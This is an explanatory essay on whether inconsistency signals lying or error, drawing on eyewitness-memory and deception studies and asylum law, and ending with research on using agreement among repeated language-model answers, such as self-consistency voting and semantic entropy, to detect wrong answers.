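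Contradictions were too rare for Hudson and colleagues to analyse, which seriously limits what their study can show about cases like the blue and green cars. The liars also had an unusually easy task, because they had a written summary to work from and had to remember what they had said for only a few minutes.

Dianiska and Meissner (2023), in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory for the truth*, used a longer delay and made participants invent more. Students completed a scavenger hunt in two pairs of campus buildings. They told an interviewer the truth about one pair, and in place of the other they described a visit to a third pair where they had not been. Of the 99 participants in the analysis, 70 told both stories and repeated them a week later, and the other 29 were interviewed only after the week had passed.

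This time the true stories had more details in common across the two interviews, averaging 19.6 against 16.9 for the false ones. But they were also longer, averaging 28.1 details against 25.3. The repeated details were about 70 percent of the average length for true stories and 67 percent for false ones, so most of the apparent advantage in consistency may be due to length. True and false stories did not differ significantly in omitted or added details.

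The first interviewer's way of asking questions affected omissions much more than lying did. Participants who answered follow-up questions about things they had mentioned gave more details at first, and left more of them out a week later, than those who retold their stories in reverse order. Dianiska and Meissner suggest that the questions brought out trivial details, such as a man with big black glasses one participant had noticed, which were easy to forget or not worth repeating. A lawyer comparing the two statements could present each missing detail as an inconsistency, although the first interviewer's questions had done much to cause the omissions.

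Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist that psychologists in several Western European countries and Canada use to assess statements in sexual abuse cases, treats unprompted corrections as a sign of truth, on the theory that liars avoid them for fear of sounding suspicious. The evidence for this is weak. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) report in *Verbal Lie Detection* that in studies of adults, truth tellers scored on average only 0.13 standard deviations higher than liars on criteria of this kind, barely enough to tell the groups apart.

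### Questions a liar has not prepared for

Repeating a story works best for liars who can predict the second interview, so several researchers have tried changing the interview's form without warning. In *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility*, Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012) had people either describe their activities in words or sketch the room where the activities had supposedly taken place. Ten minutes later, they gave a second account in the same form or the other one. Liars contradicted themselves more than truth tellers did, and changing the form made liars even less consistent. Truth tellers can describe or draw the room from the same memory, but a liar who has prepared only a verbal account may have to invent the layout.

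Some surprises don't have this effect. In the experiment by Hudson and colleagues, about half the participants had to retell the documentary backwards the second time. They omitted 99 details on average, compared with 63 for those who told it in the normal order, but the increase was similar for truth tellers and liars. An interviewer who made the task harder for everyone would mainly get more inconsistency, from honest people as well as liars.

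Masip and colleagues designed their interviews to be hard only for liars. Twenty-four innocent students did four small tasks in an office, including playing Tetris and looking up "dinosaur" on Wikipedia. Twenty-four guilty students stole a wallet, and could then ask an experimenter anything about the innocent tasks to prepare an alibi. Only five of their 215 questions were about peripheral details such as the office furnishings. An interviewer then asked each student 16 specific questions about the alibi and requested quick answers. A week later, another interviewer asked the same questions. Most of the students had not expected a second interview.

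Innocent students gave the same answer both times to 89 percent of the questions, and guilty students to 71 percent, so guilty students were about 2.6 times as likely to change a given answer. If a student was initially as likely to be innocent as guilty, a single change would lower the probability of innocence from 50 percent to just over 25 percent. Surprisingly, the gap was wider on the central questions, which the guilty students had prepared for, than on the peripheral ones. Classifying students by their overall consistency gave the right verdict for 69 percent of them, compared with 54 percent for the interviewers' own judgment.

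The researchers also knew the right answers, which was far more useful. Innocent students answered 84 percent of the questions correctly and guilty students 33 percent, and accuracy separated the two groups perfectly. The experiment was small, and police rarely know so much about an alibi. But they can often check parts of one. For example, a suspect who invented a visit to a police station may not know who was on duty there.

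These results support much of what cross-examiners do. A skilled lawyer asks for details that a truthful witness could supply and a liar may not have prepared, then compares the answers with documents and other witnesses' testimony. Lawyers also have good reason to pursue a contradiction on a material point, because at least one of the statements must be false and asking about it gives the witness a chance to explain why. The studies give much less support to reading out a list of things the witness left out of a police statement.

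In the same report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules observed that lawyers cannot cross-examine a machine, and proposed for public comment a new Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. If no expert witness presented such evidence, it would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. The committee expected judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances similar to those of the case. Validation would catch errors that a machine makes consistently, which a search for inconsistencies would miss.

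### Asylum claims

Asylum decisions are particularly hard. People who flee persecution often cannot bring documents or witnesses, so the decision may depend on whether an official believes their story. They may have to tell it on arrival, in a written application and at a hearing, sometimes years apart and through different interpreters.

Some US appeals courts used to let immigration judges disbelieve an asylum applicant because of an inconsistency only if it went to the heart of the claim. For someone who said that soldiers had tortured them, a contradiction about the torture would count, but a wrong date for a cousin's wedding probably would not. The REAL ID Act of 2005 removed this restriction, so judges may now rely on any inconsistency as long as they consider the "totality of the circumstances". In *Shrestha v. Holder* (2010), one appeals court held that judges still can't rely on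 trivial inconsistencies that have no bearing on the applicant's truthfulness.

Appeals courts also disagree about the old maxim. In *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), one court criticised an immigration judge for following the maxim, which it called a discredited doctrine, and for failing to separate material lies from innocent mistakes. In *Li v. Holder* (2013), another court accepted that an immigration judge could use the maxim to reject one claim because of material inconsistencies in another claim.

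In research published in 2002, Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in Britain twice, between three and 32 weeks apart, to study how consistent their accounts were. All of them already had permission to stay, so they had nothing to gain by inventing a story. At each interview they described a traumatic event and a non-traumatic one, and answered questions about the details.

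Discrepancies between the two interviews were common, and more so in details the refugees considered peripheral than in central ones. Refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress also had more discrepancies when the interviews were further apart, which suggests that a slow asylum process could make some applicants less consistent. The REAL ID Act lets judges rely on the kind of discrepancy that these refugees produced most often, even though they had no motive to deceive.

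The study had no comparison group of people with invented claims, so it gives only one of the two rates in the likelihood ratio. If applicants with invented claims were inconsistent far more often than truthful ones, discrepancies would still be useful evidence. Their usefulness also depends heavily on whether a judge counts them or just looks for one.

Suppose an honest applicant gives matching answers on 95 percent of details and a lying one on 90 percent, and a judge compares 50 details, each independent of the others. The honest applicant would have a 92 percent chance of at least one discrepancy, and the lying applicant more than 99 percent, so finding at least one would be almost useless as evidence of lying. The number of discrepancies would be more informative, since the lying applicant would average five and the honest one 2.5. More interviews and more questions make it easier for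 a judge to find some inconsistency in an honest account.

There is still a reasonable argument for letting judges consider peripheral details. The alibi experiment showed that liars prepare mainly for the obvious questions, so a judge who had to ignore everything outside the heart of the claim would lose one way to catch them. Without other evidence, comparing an applicant's statements may be the only check.

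But while doubt about a prosecution witness in a criminal trial helps the defendant, and the law accepts that some guilty people will go free as a result, doubt about an asylum applicant can send an honest person back to persecution. Judges can reduce that risk by asking applicants to explain a discrepancy before relying on it, as Rule 613 ordinarily requires at a federal trial. They can also apply Story's test from 1822 and give the most weight to contradictions about things the applicant could hardly be mistaken about.

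## Omissions, additions and contradictions in honest witnesses' memory

The refugees whom Herlihy, Scragg and Turner interviewed had no reason to lie, yet their accounts changed between interviews. Nobody could check those accounts against the original events. Laboratory researchers can make this check because they choose the event. Volunteers watch a crime on film and describe it twice, usually some days apart, and the researchers compare every detail of both accounts with the film. They can work out from this which changes are signs of error when nobody is lying.

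### Why honest accounts change

The common view of memory as a store that gradually empties can explain why a witness leaves things out of a later account, but not why the witness adds true details to it. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (Krix, Sauerland and colleagues, 2015) summarises a fuller explanation that the psychologists Ronald Fisher, Neil Brewer and Gregory Mitchell gave in 2009.

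Honest witnesses can recall different details when given different cues. A cue is anything that brings a memory to mind, such as the wording of a question. A witness describing a robber may remember a torn sleeve. A week later, while drawing the street, the same witness may remember a bicycle outside the shop but not think of the sleeve. The witness had both memories on both days, but each interview cued only one. Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, point out that a witness's surroundings and state of mind also act as cues, so recall can vary even if the interviewer asks the same question. Changing cues can therefore explain why witnesses add details as well as omit them, whereas fading memory explains only the omissions.

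People also remember the parts of a complicated event more or less separately, so a mistake about one part is a poor guide to how accurate the rest of their description is.

*The Effects of Varied Retrieval Cues on Reminiscence in Eyewitness Memory* (Gilbert and Fisher, 2006) tested how changing the cues affects recall. 168 psychology students watched a three-minute police training film of a robbery, then wrote down what they remembered soon afterwards and again 48 hours later. Some were asked just to describe the robbery. Others were asked to go through it in chronological or reverse order, or to imagine it from the robber's or the police officer's point of view. Students whose instructions changed between the two sessions added more new details. As Dianiska and Meissner note, they also omitted fewer old ones. That is harder to explain, because new cues should fail to prompt some of the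 memories that the old cues prompted.

Gilbert and Fisher found that 98 percent of the students added at least two details. According to Stanley and Benjamin, the average student repeated 20.4 details, omitted 9.2 and added 8.4, so nearly three in ten details in the second account were new. A lawyer looking for an inconsistency in these honest accounts would almost always have found one.

### How accurate each kind of detail is

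Krix and colleagues showed 84 German police students a film, just over two minutes long, in which a man steals a wallet from a woman's bag while his accomplice asks her for directions. About half an hour later, some of the students wrote down everything they could remember. The others filled in the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that asks witnesses to imagine being back at the scene, sketch it, and describe the people and events under separate headings. A week later, all the students filled in the booklet. The researchers scored the accounts against a list of 685 details, which were so small that "the thief sat at the rightmost table" counted as four.

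They also showed the film to 81 Dutch detectives with an average of almost 13 years' experience of interviewing witnesses. The detectives read a description of the interviews and guessed how accurate the witnesses had been.

The table compares the results with those of Gilbert and Fisher and those of a third experiment, reported in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* (2013). In that experiment, Odinot, Memon and colleagues interviewed 80 students and university staff in person about a film of a man stalking a woman. Each figure is the percentage of details that were correct.

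| Kind of detail | Krix and colleagues | Detectives' guess | Gilbert and Fisher | Odinot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 92 | 55 | 95 | 88 |
| Omitted from the second account | 86 | 38 | 93 | about 70 |
| Added in the second account | 86 | 29 | 87 | about 70 |
| Contradictory | 40 | 25 | 49 | too rare to measure |

Repeated details were the most accurate in all three experiments, so a detail that a witness mentions twice deserves a little more confidence. But in the experiments that could measure all four kinds of detail, contradictory details were much less accurate than the other three kinds. Added details were right more than twice as often as contradictory ones, though the detectives thought the two were about equally inaccurate.

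Additions are at a disadvantage because a witness always produces an added detail later than an omitted one, after more time to forget. Stanley and Benjamin removed this difference in a study where students memorised drawings or objects on a table and then listed them from memory. One group took its second test 11 minutes after studying the items, and another group took its first test after the same delay. The researchers compared items that the first group added at 11 minutes with items that the other group produced at 11 minutes and later omitted. They found no significant difference in accuracy, though the comparison had only a moderate chance of detecting a small one. Both kinds of item were less accurate than repeated items, which suggests that accuracy depends on how easily a memory comes to mind, whichever interview it appears in.

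Witnesses also repeated errors. In Odinot and colleagues' study, they made an average of 13.2 errors in the second interview, 7.2 of which they had already made in the first, so comparing the two accounts would have missed more than half of the errors. The second interview added about 15 new correct details and six new errors per witness, and the accuracy of everything the witness had said fell from 84 to 81 percent. An investigator with no other leads might accept that loss of accuracy to get the new details.

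### What the detectives believed

The detectives expected the witnesses to be less accurate and to contradict themselves more often than they did. They predicted that overall accuracy would fall from 46 percent in the first interview to 27 percent in the second, but it was 87 percent in the first and 86 percent in the second. Only 3.4 percent of the details in the second account contradicted the first. Detectives who had not yet taken a set of lessons on interviewing witnesses guessed 19 percent, and those who had taken them guessed 30 percent.

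These guesses are not very consistent with each other. When asked directly, the detectives put overall accuracy in the second interview at 27 percent, but their figures for each kind of detail, weighted by how common they thought each kind was, imply roughly 42 percent. The order in which they ranked the four kinds, and in particular their low opinion of additions, probably matters more than the exact numbers.

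Other people share that opinion. Krix and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst asked students to guess how accurate added details were. The students guessed 19 percent, but the actual figure was 84 percent. In 2015 Oeberst tested law students who had seen a staged event in person. According to Stanley and Benjamin, the details these students added were about as accurate as those they omitted, and only slightly less accurate than those they repeated.

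When Krix and colleagues asked the detectives to explain their answers, 48 percent mentioned outside influence, such as press reports, conversations with other witnesses, or information leaked by the police. Another 14 percent thought witnesses fill in gaps, and 10 percent thought memory declines with time. Only one detective mentioned that a witness may be unable to recall everything in the first interview.

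The worry about outside influence is reasonable. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a film of a theft and took their statements. Four weeks later, the students were cross-examined by a trainee barrister who had heard that changes to four particular points in their evidence would help the client. Most of the students (73 percent) changed at least one of those points, and 14 percent changed three. They had no reason to lie, and much of the change must have come from the questioning.

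Krix and colleagues, by contrast, told their witnesses not to discuss the film and used written interviews without leading questions, so their figure of 86 percent for added details applies to witnesses nobody has tried to influence. A detective who hears a new detail from a real witness should ask where it came from and whether the latest interview included any cue that was missing from the earlier one. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, similarly advises interviewers to identify the type of inconsistency before drawing conclusions about accuracy.

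### Whether the later version can be right

Krix and colleagues write that a contradictory detail in the second interview cannot have more than a 50 percent chance of being right. This is nearly true, but the limit applies to the two versions together. Let a be the share of contradictions in which the earlier version is right, and b the share in which the later one is. Both versions can't be right, so

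a + b ≤ 1, and therefore (a + b)/2 ≤ 1/2

The average accuracy of the two versions can't exceed one half, but b, the accuracy of the later version, can be anything up to 1. If ten witnesses all gave the wrong hair colour at the scene and corrected it a week later, all their later versions would be right. Dianiska and Meissner mention an innocent suspect who gives a mistaken alibi and then realises the error. Correcting it means contradicting the first statement, which may make the correction look suspicious.

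The distinction matters when comparing the two contradiction figures in the table, because the researchers scored them differently. Gilbert and Fisher averaged the accuracy of both versions. Two contradictory versions can't both be right, so this average can't exceed 50 percent. Their 49 percent is therefore almost the highest figure possible, though it is far below the 95 percent for repeated details. It means that one of the two versions was right in about 98 percent of contradictions. An honest witness who says "blond" and later "brown" has made a mistake, but the robber's hair was very probably one of the two.

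Krix and colleagues scored only the later version, which was right 40 percent of the time, so the earlier version could have been right in up to 60 percent of cases. If one of the two was nearly always right in their experiment too, a detective who had to choose would have done better with the earlier version, which would have been right about 58 percent of the time. That would make sense, since the witnesses gave the earlier version half an hour after the film and the later one a week after. It would also be a modest argument for letting jurors treat an earlier statement as evidence. But the researchers did not report how often the earlier versions were right, and the average witness produced only about four contradictions.

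### Whether the rest of the account suffers

The evidence so far concerns only the detail that changed. Lawyers who expose a contradiction usually hope the jury will also doubt everything else the witness said. That doubt is justified only if witnesses who contradict themselves more often are less accurate on other points.

Several experiments have looked for such a link. In the oldest, reported in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), Brewer, Potter and colleagues interviewed witnesses twice, two weeks apart, about a film of a robbery. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10 percent of the variance in overall accuracy between witnesses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.10) in either direction. The table lists this result with the later ones. Except in the experiment by Odinot and colleagues, a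 negative correlation means that less consistent witnesses were less accurate. Odinot and colleagues counted repeated details, so a positive correlation means the same in their experiment.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Accuracy of | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues | Contradictions, or overall agreement | Whole account | At most about 0.32 in size |
| Gilbert and Fisher | Added details | Whole account | −0.15, not significant |
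| Odinot and colleagues | Share of details repeated | Both accounts combined | 0.16, not significant |
| Krix and colleagues | Added details | Second account | −0.03, not significant |
| Krix and colleagues | Contradictions | Second account | −0.50 |
| Krix and colleagues | Contradictions | Rest of the second account | −0.32 |
| Stanley and Benjamin | Omitted and added items | Repeated items | −0.55, or −0.25 without outliers |

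The −0.50 figure overstates how much contradictions reveal about the rest of a witness's account. Contradictions are often wrong themselves, so a witness with many of them will have a less accurate account even if everything else in it is correct. The fairer figure is −0.32, which leaves the contradictions out of the accuracy measure. Brewer and colleagues also found that contradictions were more closely linked to accuracy in the second interview than to overall accuracy. The number of contradictions and overall agreement together predicted overall accuracy better than either did alone.

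The details that witnesses add later have hardly any link to their overall accuracy. In a master's thesis with the same title as the later article, Gilbert (2004) reported that every participant added something and that additions did not correlate significantly with overall accuracy. New details are therefore not a good reason to doubt the rest of a witness's account.

Stanley and Benjamin reported the result most damaging to inconsistent witnesses, but their participants recalled lists of separate items rather than events, and they did not analyse contradictions separately. Their correlation also depends heavily on a few people. Leaving out 12 of the 226 students, whose scores were far from the average, reduced it from −0.55 to −0.25, and the share of variance explained from 30 percent to 6 percent. Arguably, those students should be kept in, because a jury has most reason to worry about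 a witness who changes almost everything. Stanley and Benjamin conclude that only excessive inconsistency should arouse suspicion.

The scoring may also explain some of the link. The main analysis counted an item as correct only if the student typed its exact expected name, so careless spelling could make someone look both inaccurate and inconsistent. In the experiment with objects on a table, accepting synonyms and minor misspellings weakened the correlation from −0.46 to −0.30. Without outliers it was −0.15 and no longer significant.

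### Cautious and talkative witnesses

Stanley and Benjamin expected to find a link because people differ in how sure they need to be before they mention something. Someone with a low threshold reports weak memories as well as strong ones. Weak memories are more often wrong, and whether a person recalls them depends more on the cues.

Suppose two witnesses have equally good memories of a robbery. Each has ten strong memories, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and ten weak ones, each with a 60 percent chance. One witness is cautious and reports only the strong memories, giving the same ten details in both interviews. The other is talkative and also reports any weak memory that comes to mind. Each weak memory has a 50 percent chance of coming to mind in each interview.

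On average, the talkative witness repeats 12.5 details, omits 2.5 and adds 2.5. Of the repeated details, 88 percent are right, compared with 95 percent for the cautious witness, because they include some weak memories that happened to come up twice. The talkative witness is less consistent and less accurate, even on repeated details, although both remember the robbery equally well. Over the two interviews, the talkative witness also reports 14 true details, against 9.5 for the cautious one, so an investigator who wanted leads might prefer the less consistent witness.

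This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure anyone's threshold. Some students may have paid less attention to the drawings, which would also make them less accurate and less consistent. In that case, the less consistent person would have the worse memory.

### How far the experiments conflict

With samples of this size, chance can change a correlation considerably. By the usual formula, the −0.32 of Krix and colleagues is compatible with any true value between −0.11 and −0.50. The range for Stanley and Benjamin without outliers is −0.12 to −0.37. For Gilbert and Fisher, it is about zero to −0.29 if all 168 students entered the calculation. A true correlation of −0.2 would fit all three, and a significant result in one experiment does not contradict a non-significant result in another. The types of inconsistency also differ, and contradictions could plausibly have a stronger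 link with accuracy than additions do.

Even the correlation of −0.32 makes little practical difference. If both measures are normally distributed and someone picks two witnesses at random, the one with more contradictions will be less accurate in the rest of their account about 60 percent of the time. A coin toss would pick the less accurate witness 50 percent of the time. The difference in accuracy is also small, because nearly all the witnesses were accurate. A witness whose number of contradictions was one standard deviation above average would be only about 1.5 percentage points less accurate elsewhere.

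One reason the link is so weak is that a witness's memories of an event are partly independent of each other. Brewer and colleagues scored accuracy separately for different aspects of the robbery, such as the robbers' appearance, their actions and the bystanders, and found that accuracy on one did not predict accuracy on the others. So a lawyer who proves that a witness was wrong about the car shows very little about whether the witness described the robber accurately.

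Some people are still better witnesses than others. Tsao and Tseng (2025), in *Can within-individual consistency in episodic recall be used to retrospectively estimate eyewitness memory?*, showed participants two films of burglaries, a week apart, and tested their memory of each film a day after they saw it. Participants who were more accurate about one burglary tended to be more accurate about the other, mainly on central details, and the correlation was stronger when the two films looked alike. This is hard to reconcile with complete independence. Perhaps people differ somewhat in general ability, but what they remember of any one event depends more on where they happened to be looking.

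Tsao and Tseng suggest that investigators could show a real witness a staged crime and use the result to estimate how far to trust the witness's account of the real crime. Users can test a source in the same way, by asking it questions they already know the answers to.

### What carries over to a language model

A witness's earlier account may have an advantage because it is closer to the event, but this doesn't apply to a language model. What a model can report about the Brooklyn Bridge comes from many texts, some of which may disagree, rather than from witnessing events, and that knowledge doesn't fade from one day to the next. If a user asks what year the bridge opened in two fresh conversations and gets 1883 and then 1884, the order of the answers doesn't help in choosing between them.

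A model's answer depends partly on how the user words the question, much as a witness's recall depends on cues. An assistant that mentions the bridge's designer in one answer and its length in another is much like the student who remembered different parts of a robbery on different days. Such differences give neither the user nor a lawyer reason to call the accounts contradictory.

The high accuracy of added details is less likely to carry over to AI assistants. Researchers told the witnesses in the wallet experiment not to guess, and most of the details the witnesses added came from a film they had seen. A new detail in an assistant's answer may come from its training texts, or it may only be a plausible way to continue the sentence. The user would have to check it like any other claim. The weak correlations among witnesses also cannot show how far a model's errors on one subject extend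 to another, because they depend on how people take in a single event.

The example of the cautious and talkative witnesses applies more directly to AI assistants. Two assistants may have the same knowledge, but one may attempt every question while the other admits when it is unsure. The first will probably contradict itself more often but also give more correct answers. Anyone who compares assistants by counting contradictions should therefore also count the questions each declined to answer.

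## Agreement among repeated answers to the same question

A developer can ask a language model the same question fifty times, each time in a fresh conversation, so that no answer influences the next. Researchers began using this technique in 2022, first to get better answers and soon afterwards to identify which answers to doubt.

### From majority votes to semantic entropy

Models solve more problems if they write out their reasoning before answering. Developers used to take a single solution, produced by greedy decoding. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead used self-consistency sampling, in which they drew 40 solutions at random, ignored the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer.

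In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between the stops? Greedy decoding gave 40, because the solution left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions gave the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions agree on the answer, while incorrect ones tend to give different answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the most common answer among the samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, and five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit. Accuracy was also higher on problems where more of the samples agreed, so low agreement could be a sign that an answer is wrong.

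Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers. Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales extended the idea to prose in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). Their method generates several more passages on the same subject and checks each sentence of the first passage against them. If a biography gives someone's birthplace as Leeds and the other passages name four different towns, Leeds is probably wrong. They tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. The most accurate version uses a language model to judge whether each new passage supports each sentence, so checking an eight-sentence passage against 20 others would take 160 queries. A correct sentence can also lack support because the other passages covered different things.

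Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. It takes three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
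3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread over them:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the Brooklyn Bridge opened. Seven answers give 1883, two give 1884 and one gives 1870. The groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten matching answers would have an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would have an entropy of 2.30. If the three dissenting answers had all been 1884, self-agreement would still be 70 percent, but the entropy would fall to 0.61 because the answers would be less scattered.

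The full version of the method weights each answer by the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. The counting version used here performs about as well and needs only the text, so it also works for an assistant whose provider keeps those probabilities private.

The grouping step can separate answers that agree. "24 May 1883" implies "1883", but "1883" doesn't imply the exact day, so a strict judge would put them in separate groups, which would suggest uncertainty where there is none. Farquhar and colleagues describe a false alarm of this kind involving the launch date of a television service.

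Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy calculated from exact wordings. Farquhar and colleagues also applied semantic entropy to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which they split into 150 factual claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then sampled new answers to those questions. This avoids penalising a claim just because another biography left it out.

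The method's developers designed it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The developers say the method doesn't help when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

### Why fresh conversations are better

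A user without special software might ask the same question several times in one conversation. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) compared this with asking in a new conversation each time. They put each question to eight models 30 times each way.

GPT-4o chose 7 in about 70 percent of separate conversations when asked for a random digit. In the long conversation, where its input included its earlier choices, it used all ten digits almost equally often. That suits a request for random digits, but its answers also became more varied on hard factual questions, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi. On those questions, the most common answer's share fell from an average of 68 percent in separate conversations to 39 percent in the long one. On easy questions, GPT-4o kept giving the right answer in both settings. There were only nine hard questions, so the exact figures matter less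 than the pattern.

Once earlier answers are part of the input, the next answer isn't a new draw from the same probabilities. A model may copy its first answer, or it may move away from it, perhaps because people who repeat a question are usually dissatisfied with the reply. The number of matching answers then partly measures these tendencies. Earlier messages on other subjects can also affect the answer. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a Llama model answered some questions differently depending on the preceding conversation.

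Asking again in one conversation still has some use. Vo and colleagues treat an answer as suspect if it is common across separate conversations but rare when the question is repeated in a single long conversation. Adding this check to others improved decisions about which answers to accept by 2.9 percentage points on standard question sets, a small gain for 30 extra turns.

A few fresh answers can only reveal severe uncertainty. If a model gives one date 60 percent of the time and another date 40 percent of the time, three fresh answers will all match 28 percent of the time, and ten will all match less than 1 percent of the time.

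### How well agreement predicts correctness

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. Half the questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and half from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Self-agreement was higher when the most common answer was right, but the rank correlation between self-agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and question set. By a rough calculation, that range corresponds to AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.85.

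The table shows the GPQA results when at least 80 percent of the samples agreed. The last column, calculated from Ding's other figures, gives the share of the model's wrong majority answers that reached this level of agreement.

| Model | Questions with 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 39% | 48% |
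| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 71% |

Consistency was also a poor guide to which model was more often right. On the same GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 89 percent of the time on average and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 82 percent, but GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48 percent of the time and mini's 52 percent. Ding found a similar pattern in a check of three Claude models. Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more than Sonnet 4.6 did, but was right on 58 percent of questions against Sonnet's 63 percent. With 48 questions, that gap is only two or three answers, too few to conclude that the more consistent model is worse.

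Some of the agreement depended on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35 percent of them. A model that picks option C every time may be favouring the letter. Ding also warns that a minority of the GPQA questions look ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would make some correct answers count as confident errors.

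The GPT-4.1 models don't reason at length unless told to, but the newest assistants do. To isolate the effect of reasoning, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two open Qwen3 models in which a developer can turn reasoning on or off without changing anything else. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode.

| AUROC of self-agreement | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
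|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, MATH-500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Larger model, MATH-500 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Smaller model, four other sets | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Larger model, four other sets | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Self-agreement remained a good signal, especially on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Its AUROC was slightly lower with reasoning on, probably because reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38 to 51 percent, and it rose in all ten comparisons of this kind. The drop in AUROC is less certain, because it did not appear on every question set and disappeared when Althoubi compared different models instead of two modes of the same one.

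The models were also wrong much less often when they used reasoning. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. A user would normally be better off with reasoning on, even though agreement among the answers would then be a slightly weaker sign that they are right.

Low AUROCs on multiple-choice questions partly reflect guessing. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and picks one of four options at random for the rest. A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so no measure based on the model's own output can rank the lucky guess higher more than half the time. Althoubi applies this assumption to Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered 38.6 percent of GPQA questions correctly. On this assumption, it knew about 18 percent of the answers, and 53 percent of its correct answers were luck, so its highest possible AUROC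 was 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735. Its actual AUROC, 0.605, is low even against that maximum, but less so than against a maximum of 1. The same calculation would give GPT-4.1 a maximum of about 0.82 on Ding's questions, so guessing explains only part of its poor result.

Agreement can also save computation. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50 for the same error rate. The rule depends only on further samples being unlikely to change the consensus, whether or not the consensus is right.

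### Stable errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repeating the question can't reveal. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a stable error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any differed. A higher temperature or more samples would turn some stable errors into inconsistent ones.

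They counted the stable and inconsistent errors that nine Qwen and Llama models made on science and trivia questions. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many stable errors or slightly more.

A consistent answer from a larger model can deserve more trust even when a larger share of that model's errors are consistent. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. The small one makes 300 inconsistent errors and 60 consistent ones, and the large one makes 60 of each. Consistent errors make up 17 percent of the small model's errors and 50 percent of the large model's, so asking again would catch a smaller share of the large model's errors. But if the small model also gives 500 consistent right answers and the large one gives 800, the chance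 that a consistent answer is wrong is 11 percent for the small model and 7 percent for the large one.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods detect each kind of error. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when all the wrong answers in the test were inconsistent errors, and 0.46 when they were all stable. The second figure sounds damning, since guessing would score 0.5, but it follows almost entirely from how they chose the errors. If a wrong answer never varies, its entropy is zero, and no right answer can have a lower one. The best a right answer can do is tie, which counts as half. If 92 percent of the right answers are equally steady, the AUROC is 0.92/2, or 0.46. (Some of their other models scored slightly above 0.5, which is possible because they calculated entropy from ten samples rather than the 15 that defined a stable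 error.)

The proportion of a model's errors that are stable matters in practice. An AUROC averages over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the overall figure is a weighted average of the two results. The table applies this weighting to the figures for Llama.

| Share of errors that are stable | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.57 |

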